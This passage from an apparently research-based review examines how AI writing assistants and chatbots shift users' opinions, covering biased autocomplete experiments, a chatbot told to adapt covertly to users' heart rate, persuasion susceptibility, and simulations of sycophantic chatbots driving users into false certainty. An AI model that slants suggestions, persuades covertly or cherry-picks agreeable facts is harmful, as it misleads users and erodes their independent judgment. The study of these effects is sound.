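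Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The first figure probably slightly overstates how many people failed to notice the slant, because the question combined two judgments and someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer it. The denials are stronger evidence that people didn't notice the influence, since comparison with the control group shows that the suggestions did influence people on average.

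The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, so the experiments show what a biased autocomplete can do, not what today's products do. The researchers also measured opinions only shortly after the writing, and nobody knows whether the shift would last or grow with daily use.

### Do people come to believe what they have written?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that the act of writing caused the shift. People who write an essay against their own views often move towards the position they defended. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which students who believed they had freely chosen to write such an essay changed their opinion. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held the new opinion all along. In similar experiments, people whom researchers forced or heavily paid to write the essay didn't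 change their minds, presumably because they could attribute what they wrote to the pressure or the payment. Autocomplete applies no visible pressure, so its users have little reason to doubt that the resulting opinion is their own.

Williams-Ceci gives Dolan three explanations for how writing might change an opinion. People may adjust their views because they find a mismatch between their words and their views uncomfortable (*cognitive dissonance*). They may infer what they think from what they wrote, as an outside reader would (*self-perception*). Or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards (*biased scanning*).

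People's opinions don't shift only because they adopt the sentences they accept. In the first experiment, roughly 30% of people with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than the average user, which makes their shift more striking. But because people decided for themselves whether to accept anything, the experiment can't give a reliable estimate of the effect on this group.

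Dissonance and self-perception could still be at work if people rejected a suggestion and then made the same point in their own words. Biased scanning fits more easily, since it only requires them to have read the suggestion while working out what to say. It might also explain why the list had less effect, since readers saw all the arguments at once, before they needed any. Gradual persuasion by argument looks less likely, because posts in the 2023 study leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and didn't lean further as suggestions accumulated. Williams-Ceci says the new experiments weren't designed to settle the mechanism.

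### Adaptation the user can't see

Autocomplete suggestions are visible on the screen, but a chatbot can adjust its arguments to information that the user doesn't know it has. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the researchers passed the measurements to the model and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

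Before participants were told that the chatbot was using the signals, they rated the adapting version 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all four rounds of conversation, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, but the researchers found no clear change in the effect on opinions. One participant knew by then that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with" them.

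With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions. That style alone may have made it more persuasive, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot read people's emotions. Giving it someone else's heart rate would be a good test of whether it did. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the drop in ratings. The study had only 24 participants and is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

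It does illustrate a more general problem, which is that finding a chatbot persuasive and moving towards its position are different things. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but moved more when it disagreed with them. This is partly inevitable, because someone who already agrees has less room to move. Still, a person who watches out only for arguments that feel persuasive may be guarding against the wrong conversations. (People also tend to see chatbots that flatter them as unbiased.)

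### Noticing without correcting

Some people notice that an AI system is biased, but it is unclear how much that helps. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans consult a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5.

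Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people who used a biased model said afterwards that it was biased. They found no sign that these people had been influenced less than the rest, but warn that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Many of the 54% may also have guessed, since a random answer had a fair chance of being right.

People can report the influence correctly and still go along with it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The AI always used the same evidence to argue for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. For half the participants, it framed the arguments around their personal circumstances and values. With this tailoring, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. The tailoring also moved people closer to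 the AI's ranking.

Participants noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced. But they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, so their opinion of the AI indicated little about its effect on their decision. Rahman and colleagues had chosen shares that a sensible investor could rank in any order, so no ranking was objectively wrong. Some participants may have seen no reason to correct for the influence, because the tailored arguments helped them think about what they wanted.

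The warnings in the second autocomplete experiment are a stronger test because the researchers told participants about the bias instead of relying on them to notice it. They warned some before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

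Warnings about AI sometimes work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI system's mistakes in a visual task.

The warning may have failed partly because it was general and left out most of what a person needs to correct an opinion. To undo the effect of the email program, the woman would have to know which way it pushed her, how far, and what she would have thought without it. The warning could tell her only the direction, at most. She might try to remember her earlier view, but the busing and essay experiments suggest that her memory may already have shifted to match her new view. Specific corrections have worked better. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello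 and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the beliefs they had produced. That remedy works only where there are false claims to correct, and a slanted set of reasonable points may contain none.

Feedback from outside the conversation can make people much better at telling a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned to rely on a chatbot that was always right much more than on one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, a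 difference the researchers didn't treat as meaningful.

Unlike a physics question, the woman's question about her colleague has no answer key. She may eventually learn how her manager took the complaint, but not whether she would have made it if the program had suggested different sentences.

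## Who is most easily influenced?

Researchers have not found a type of person whom AI systems can reliably sway. People who trust AI report being influenced by it more, but the evidence on personality is weak and inconsistent. Influence seems to depend a lot on the question, for instance on how sure someone already is of the answer.

*Susceptibility* here means how much an attempt at influence changes a person's beliefs or actions. It could be a stable trait or a passing state, or it could depend on the situation. If it is a trait, a chatbot could sway the woman whose presentation was stolen as easily in June as in March, and as easily about her diet as about her job. If it is a state, she would be easier to sway when she is exhausted or lonely. If the situation matters most, almost anyone who knew as little as she does about grievance procedures would accept the chatbot's account of them.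 A personality questionnaire could warn her about a trait, but not about a passing state or a situation.

### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

Carrillo and colleagues looked for such traits in Talk2AI, a study of 770 Italian adults in spring 2025. Each participant had one conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, or a model from DeepSeek or Mistral) and on the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics). Each side sent ten messages per conversation. Before each conversation, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and trust in language models. Afterwards they rated, on a scale up to 100, how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

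People who trusted language models more reported more change, and trust was the strongest predictor. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, as did those with a high *need for cognition*, meaning they enjoy effortful thought.

A machine-learning model that combined these traits with demographic details and features of the conversations explained 34% of the variance in reported change, meaning its squared errors were about a third smaller than if it had predicted the average for everyone. In a more conventional statistical model, the measured factors explained 17% of the variance, and adding a personal baseline for each participant raised this to 55%.

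The increase from 17% to 55% means that some people consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires didn't measure. Those differences may reflect a trait, but because nobody switched topics, they could also reflect how settled each person's view of climate change was or how they tended to use the rating slider. The study can't show whether someone who is easily moved on climate is also easily moved on health.

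*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) also measured personality crudely, with two statements for each trait. One of the two for agreeableness was "I am a person who generally trusts others", so the finding about agreeableness may partly repeat the one about trust. The researchers dropped the statement "the final word is always mine" from the trust questionnaire because the answers fitted poorly with the rest of the scale. This suggests that people can believe they keep the final word whether or not they trust AI in other ways.

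In another experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), none of the five standard personality traits predicted how far a conversation with an AI system shifted people's confidence in experts. Trust in the system did, but trust in its competence and emotional trust in it worked in opposite directions. A single score for "trust in AI" may therefore hide this difference.

### Are only susceptible people persuaded?

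The title of the main Talk2AI paper states that language models "can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans". The study doesn't support the word "only", because it had no comparison group of people who didn't talk to a chatbot. Suppose a conversation shifts distrustful people's attitudes by 6 points and trusting people's by 12. Trust would then predict attitude change, even though the chatbot had persuaded both groups. To show that distrustful people are immune, researchers would have to find no difference in attitude change between those who talked to a chatbot and those who didn't.

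It is also unclear what participants meant when they reported a change. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the person's arguments but didn't tell them to argue for a particular side. They also encouraged participants to challenge the replies. Someone who came away with better reasons for the same view could reasonably have reported a change. Carrillo and colleagues print an example record in which a participant was still 100% convinced of their initial arguments but rated the change in their opinion at 50.

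Carrillo and colleagues recommend reading the measure as a person's sense of having been influenced. The autocomplete experiments showed that people often don't notice when an AI system has influenced them. So the traits in Talk2AI may partly describe people who notice influence, or who are willing to admit it. An agreeable person might report a change out of politeness. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who did may have been unusually well disposed towards chatbots.

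### When more thought means more persuasion

People who like to think hard reported being influenced more, which Petty and Cacioppo's model may explain. On the model's central route, careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If a chatbot points out a real gap in their reasoning, people who enjoy reasoning are more likely to follow the point and accept it.

Jones and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, which fits this explanation. Their AI advisors often argued for a false answer, and people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting. Need for cognition was the only one of ten parts of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion that still predicted the outcome after the researchers corrected for testing all ten.

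The two studies differed in many other ways, including the country, the topics and the measure of influence, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would give the same people strong arguments for true claims and weak arguments for false ones, and check whether those with a higher need for cognition are persuaded more by the strong arguments and less by the weak ones. Even if they are, careful thought protects people only against errors they can detect, and thinking alone would not reveal that a plausible statistic was invented.

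### Arguing less with a machine

People's beliefs about their conversation partner can also affect how easily they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published the same year in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others to an AI chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position.

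People who thought they were talking to a machine argued back less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. When people *counterargue*, or object to what they are told, they come up with reasons for their existing view, which strengthens it. For example, someone who answers "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" has given herself another argument for mornings.

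According to Tomaino, this is because people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded.

Three further tests support this account. The machine's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer, Tomaino reports. If people simply found machines more credible, the advantage should have remained in that case too.

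Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek have proposed a different explanation for a similar finding. They found that people were more open to opposing policy positions when they believed the message came from AI. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants thought AI was well informed, had no built-in bias and wasn't trying to persuade them. Both explanations could be right, since being willing to hear an argument is different from being persuaded by it.

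However, the label doesn't always matter. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI model that argued against it. Describing the model as a human expert rather than an AI tool made no significant difference. Perhaps people argue less with an expert than with a fellow participant, which would remove the machine's advantage. Evidence and expertise may also matter more in a dispute about facts than in one about when to exercise.

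Two studies recorded whether people believed they were dealing with an AI, but did not assign that belief at random. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4. Those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. *Reason* reports the researchers' suggestion that losing to a machine hurts the ego less, but people may also decide that an opponent is a machine because its arguments are so good. When Jones and colleagues paired people with human advisors, about half wrongly guessed that the advisor was an AI, and the guess made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded.

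A machine's position is often less fixed than people believe. Jones and colleagues instructed their models to defend an assigned answer, but the models gave in to participants so often on six questions that the researchers dropped those questions from the last experiment. If the woman whose presentation was stolen told a chatbot why its advice wouldn't work in her office, it might well change the advice. Arguing would also make her spell out her own reasons, which she might never do if she assumed it was pointless.

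### Confidence, knowledge and age

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their initial answer were harder to persuade. In the last experiment, each extra 10 percentage points of confidence cut the odds of persuasion by about a fifth, which would lower a 60% chance of being persuaded to 54%. This confidence is specific to each question, so someone who is hard to persuade about physics can still be easy to persuade about probability.

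Being confident in an answer doesn't fully protect people from influence, though. On the last questions in that experiment, participants were on average 90% sure of their initial answers, but the researchers had chosen the questions so that half of those answers were wrong. An AI advisor that had been right on all four earlier questions still persuaded people 90% of the time, while one that had been right on only two persuaded them 55% of the time. Participants were randomly assigned to an advisor, so the 35-percentage-point difference came from the situation and not from the kind of person. Costello and colleagues likewise reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who already believed them.

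Evidence on knowledge is harder to interpret. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed their concerns about genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek's V3 model. Average attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, but this study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

People who trusted scientists more shifted less, and so did those who rated themselves as more experienced with AI. Those who thought they knew more about AI shifted more, but only among the 556 participants who were wary of genetically modified food. Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more receptive to it, while using it a lot makes them familiar with its mistakes.

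Differences in people's starting views may explain the figures just as well. With other factors held constant, people who scored one point higher on trust in science began 0.30 points more favourable to the food and then shifted 0.21 points less, leaving a gap of only 0.09 points after the conversation. Many of those who trusted science already believed much of what the chatbot told them, so they may not have resisted it at all. Among the wary, people who rated their AI knowledge higher began less favourable, so they had more room to shift.

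The same pattern holds for AI experience. In the whole sample and in both halves of it, any of the three characteristics that went with a more favourable starting attitude also went with a smaller shift, and vice versa. In the much larger political experiments, people who initially disagreed also moved further than average.

According to the study's abstract, trust in science also reduced the effect among the wary, but the detailed results show no clear relationship in that group. The result for AI knowledge only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was one of 21 comparisons of this kind, and on average about one in 20 would pass by chance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who knew more about AI had less trust in its competence, but their knowledge didn't predict how far their opinions shifted.

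Age seems to matter less than one might expect. In Talk2AI, older participants found the chatbots more human and stayed more convinced of their initial arguments, but Carrillo and colleagues didn't find age to be a key predictor of reported opinion change. However, nobody in Talk2AI was over 69, and only 2% of the participants in the food experiment were over 55, so neither study shows much about people in their seventies or eighties.

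### Why differences between people are hard to measure

To find out whether a chatbot's effect is larger for trusting people, researchers have to measure it separately in trusting and distrustful people, then subtract one result from the other. Each result uses only half the sample, so it is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the average effect for everyone. Subtracting multiplies the uncertainty by about 1.4 again, so the margin of error doubles. Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the average effect.

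They usually need many more than that, because differences between groups tend to be smaller than the effect itself. Suppose that changes in people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that half of the participants talk to a chatbot, and that half of them are trusting. To have an 80% chance of detecting the result, researchers would need roughly these numbers:

| Result to detect | Participants needed |
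|---|---|
| An average effect of 10 points | 200 |
| Trusting people move 10 points more than distrustful people | 800 |
| Trusting people move 5 points more | 3,100 |
| Trusting people move 2 points more | 19,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large as the average effect thus takes 16 times as many people as detecting the effect itself. Short questionnaires raise the number further because they misclassify some trusting people, which makes the measured difference smaller. Talk2AI and the food experiment each had fewer than 1,000 participants. Studies of that size can easily miss a real difference, and any they do find is more likely to be a fluke or an overestimate.

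To test whether susceptibility is a trait, researchers would have to try to persuade the same people about several unrelated subjects on different days, with neutral conversations mixed in at random for comparison. If the same people's views shifted most each time, susceptibility would look like a trait. If the ranking changed from day to day or from subject to subject, temporary states or situations would be the better explanation. None of the studies described here ran such a test, and even a huge sample wouldn't substitute for one.

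### From a group to one person

Fitting a susceptible type is only a rough guide to how a particular person will respond. Suppose a woman and her brother both fill in the Talk2AI questionnaires, and the machine-learning model predicts that she will report a change of 60 points after a conversation and he will report 40. The model's typical error was about 25 points, so her actual answer has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 35 and 85, and his between 15 and 65. Those ranges overlap so much that there is a 29% chance he will report more change than she does.

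Without any information about the person or the conversation, the best guess would be the average for everyone, which is typically off by about 31 points. Using all the traits, demographic details and features of the conversation reduced that error by only 6 points.

A single trait is an even weaker predictor of who will be influenced. Suppose trust in AI has a 0.2 correlation with attitude change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who trusts AI more than about five in six people do would have a 58% chance of changing their attitude more than average, compared with 50% for a person picked at random. Someone who trusts it less than about five in six people do would still have a 42% chance.

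The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a person's trust changed. People who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, such as how often they use it and what they ask, and any of these could be the real cause. The woman might therefore become more suspicious of chatbots and still be just as easy to persuade.

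## What happens when people look for confirmation?

People who look for confirmation from a chatbot often get it, and can become much more confident without getting any closer to the truth. This can happen even to careful people who don't mind which answer is right, if the chatbot chooses its evidence to fit what they have said.

*Confirmation seeking* means looking for or asking about cases that would fit what one already believes. The woman whose colleague presented her work does this if she asks a chatbot for typical signs that a co-worker is stealing credit. Her motive may be wanting to be right, or she may do it out of habit, because looking for signs of something is the obvious way to find out whether it is there. A person can have either the motive or the habit without the other.

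### Wanting a conclusion and testing a guess

When people's wishes influence how they reason, psychologists call it *motivated reasoning*. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, contrasted the goal of being accurate with the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. On this account, people who want a certain conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, but accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't realise they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

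In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who had a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who had little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. If heavy consumers had doubted the article only because of what they already believed about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to reject a caffeine study rated its methods as less sound, but they still recognised which parts were stronger.

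So people can believe what they like only if they have a plausible case for it. A chatbot may loosen that limit, since it can write a reasonable-sounding case for almost any conclusion in seconds. If the woman wants to believe that her colleague acted on purpose, she no longer has to come up with the arguments herself.

People also look for confirmation when they have no stake in the answer. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

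The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on the first attempt, while 22 announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers went up in twos. Someone with that guess might try 8-10-12 and be encouraged to hear that it fits, even though it also fits the real rule. The 22 students proposed fewer than four sets on average, and about four agreed with their own ideas for every one that conflicted. The six successful students proposed an average of eight, most of which conflicted with ideas they had considered.

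In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this habit the *positive test strategy* and argue that it is often sensible. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every set that goes up in twos also fits the actual rule, that the numbers go up, so testing such sets can never prove the guess wrong. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1-3-5 would have discovered the mistake immediately.

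Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task that people found much easier. The experimenters called the sets that fitted the rule DAX and all the others MED. People treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for confirmation of each, without trying any harder to prove themselves wrong. The woman could do something similar by asking what she would expect to see if her colleague had forgotten to mention her.

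### Search terms that lean one way

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, looked for the same habit in online searches. They ran 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the first, people rated their beliefs about six topics and wrote a search term to learn more about each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

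The researchers randomly assigned people one of two opposite search terms. Those who searched for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with much more favourable views than those who searched for "nuclear energy is bad", a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. On the other five topics, the differences ranged from 0.3 to 1.1. When people in another group saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the shift came from the results rather than the wording of the search.

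The searches also affected what people chose to drink. Of the students who had looked up the benefits of caffeine, 52% picked a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

Answers from ChatGPT had similar effects, even though each one mentioned the opposing view. People who read its answer to "crime rates will go up" differed by about half a standard deviation from those who read its answer to "crime rates will go down".

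In the four studies that asked, only 5 to 11% of people said they had chosen their search terms to support what they already believed, and the effects remained when the researchers excluded those people. Leung and Urminsky conclude that the problem arises even when people genuinely want information. But people are poor at explaining their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed, so the true share looking for confirmation could be higher. The experiments that assigned search terms don't depend on people's accounts of their motives.

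Searching more didn't correct the problem. In a small study of 130 people, the final views of those who searched twice were at least as closely tied to their original beliefs as the views of those who searched once. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite search helped somewhat. The gap between the two groups was 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers asked before the search, and 1.7 when they asked afterwards.

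The researchers also tried to broaden the search by changing the tool. They built two chatbots that answered questions about age and mental ability, one giving the most relevant answer and the other giving several perspectives. The second left people with more positive views of ageing, and they found it just as useful, but the study didn't test whether those views were more accurate. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, an answer that gives both sides equal space could mislead people too.

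A user's guess can also mislead AI systems that do the searching themselves. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave such systems a wrong guess before they searched. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. Most of the drop came from confident wrong answers rather than hedged ones. A user who lets the system choose the search terms may therefore still get results that lean towards the original guess.

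### How agreeable evidence raises confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked what happens to a user who has no bias at all. Their imaginary user relies on *Bayesian updating*, which means revising a probability by the rule that says how much each new piece of evidence should count. If h is a possible explanation and d a new piece of evidence, the rule is:

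new belief in h = p(d | h) × old belief in h / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is the probability of seeing that evidence if h is true, and p(d) is its probability averaged over all the explanations the user considers possible. Evidence therefore favours the explanations that made it likely.

Suppose the user is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers up to 20, and is choosing between "any three even numbers" and "even numbers going up in twos". The first rule allows 1,000 sets and the second only eight. If the chatbot picks a set at random from those that fit the true rule, the chance of it showing her 8-10-12 is 1 in 1,000 under the first rule and 1 in 8 under the second. Seeing that set should therefore raise her odds in favour of the second rule 125-fold.

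An unbiased chatbot would do that. If the true rule were "any three even numbers", it would soon show her a sequence like 14-4-10, which rules out her guess. Over many examples, she would come to favour whichever explanation best predicts the real evidence.

A sycophantic chatbot instead asks for her guess, h\*, and picks an example that would be likely if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. To find the average result, Batista and Griffiths assume that users state each possible guess as often as they believe it. The chance of seeing a particular example is then:

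Σ p(d | h\*) × old belief in h\*, summed over all guesses h\*

This is the same quantity as p(d), so the two cancel when one averages over all the examples the chatbot might give. What remains is:

average new belief in h = Σ p(d | h) × old belief in h, summed over all examples d = old belief in h

On average, then, users learn nothing, but each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and so becomes more sure of it. Suppose 100 users each start out 70% confident in the narrow rule and 30% confident in the broad one, which is the correct rule. After a long conversation, about 70 of them will be almost certain of the narrow rule and about 30 of the broad one, so the average belief will still be 70% to 30%.

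The result depends on how users are assumed to state their guesses. If all 100 told the chatbot the guess they thought most likely, they would all get examples that favoured the narrow rule, and the average belief would move away from the truth instead of staying where it was.

### The number game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people with a version of Wason's task. The rule this time was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and they guessed and rated their confidence again, for three rounds in total. Unlike Wason's students, they didn't choose which sets to test.

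The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot. One picked examples that fitted the person's guess, and another picked examples that contradicted it. A third used a prepared list of random even numbers. The default version had no special instructions about choosing examples. The results for these four were:

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
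|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to choose. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the default version. The choice of examples may therefore matter more here than a flattering tone.

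People who saw examples that fitted their guess became more confident, including those who never found the rule. Those who saw random examples lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable because their first guesses were usually wrong. Nobody had a personal reason to prefer one number rule over another, and people apparently gave up their guesses readily once they saw evidence against them.

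The results for finding the rule are less clear. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find it less often with fitting examples than with contradictory ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.143). A contradictory example shows that a guess is wrong without showing what is right. For instance, 2-8-14 rules out "going up in twos" but still suggests that the numbers must go up in equal steps. People using the default chatbot did find the rule less often than those given contradictory examples, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

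The large gap between random examples and the default chatbot is more convincing, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. If frustrated people were more likely to leave, the random group would look more successful than it was. But even if another 16% of that group had failed to find the rule, its success rate would have been about 25%, still four times that of the default group.

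The experiment doesn't show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. It may have learned to agree during training on human ratings, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the task is abstract and has low stakes. A person's views about politics or a colleague are based on much more evidence than one set of numbers, and may be harder to change.

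### From a hunch to near certainty

Real conversations can go on for much longer than three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. In their simulations the claim is always true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

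1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever would most strengthen her belief in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
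4. The user applies Bayesian updating, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

A fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if it points towards the truth (0.6 / 0.4). A user who trusts the chatbot therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time it supports an opinion, and divides them by 1.5 each time it contradicts one. Starting from even odds, her confidence in the false opinion grows like this:

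| Supporting answers minus contradicting answers | Confidence in the false opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

No single answer is especially convincing, but twelve more answers for an opinion than against it raise the user's confidence from 50% to above 99%. As she becomes more confident, she states the opinion more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often. This happens even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

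Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from π = 0 to π = 1. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false opinion, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot and noticeably more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, when the replies contain no information about the truth, it happened in half of the conversations. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage at every level.

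A realistic level of π is hard to determine. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70%, based on a 2025 test of several models. But Batista and Griffiths note that while the test counted 58% of cases as sycophantic, the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. Newer models may behave differently, and the rate of sycophancy may also depend on the subject.

### True facts and informed users

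Preventing the sycophantic chatbot from making things up made spirals less common in a second set of simulations, though they still increased with sycophancy. The chatbot could report only true facts, but it chose the one that best supported the user's opinion. Suppose the user says she is worried about a flu shot, and that day's news includes a large study finding no harm and a report of one child's severe allergic reaction. The chatbot can support her worry by mentioning only the allergic reaction, without saying anything false.

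This works in the simulation because the chatbot can choose which fact to present. A randomly chosen fact supports the false opinion 40% of the time, but a chatbot that can choose between two facts finds at least one that supports it 64% of the time. When the user states the true opinion instead, it finds support 84% of the time. So if the chatbot always picks the most agreeable fact, its answers tend to bring the user back towards the truth when her confidence in the false opinion is below about 71%, and to push her further away when it is higher.

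The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates this rate from the conversation and uses it to discount the chatbot's answers. Such users spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was so frequent that they quickly learned to ignore it.

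When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the chatbot that stuck to facts misled informed users more often than the one that made things up. The researchers think this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect.

These remaining risks are small, however, because Bayesian updating limits them if the user's assumptions about the chatbot are right. A user who starts at 50% will then reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The uninformed user lacks this protection because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. So knowing about sycophancy helps an ideal reasoner a great deal, although even a risk well below 1% would affect many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots. Real people may benefit much less, since few could calculate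 how far to discount each answer.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in an economics example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Only 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone.

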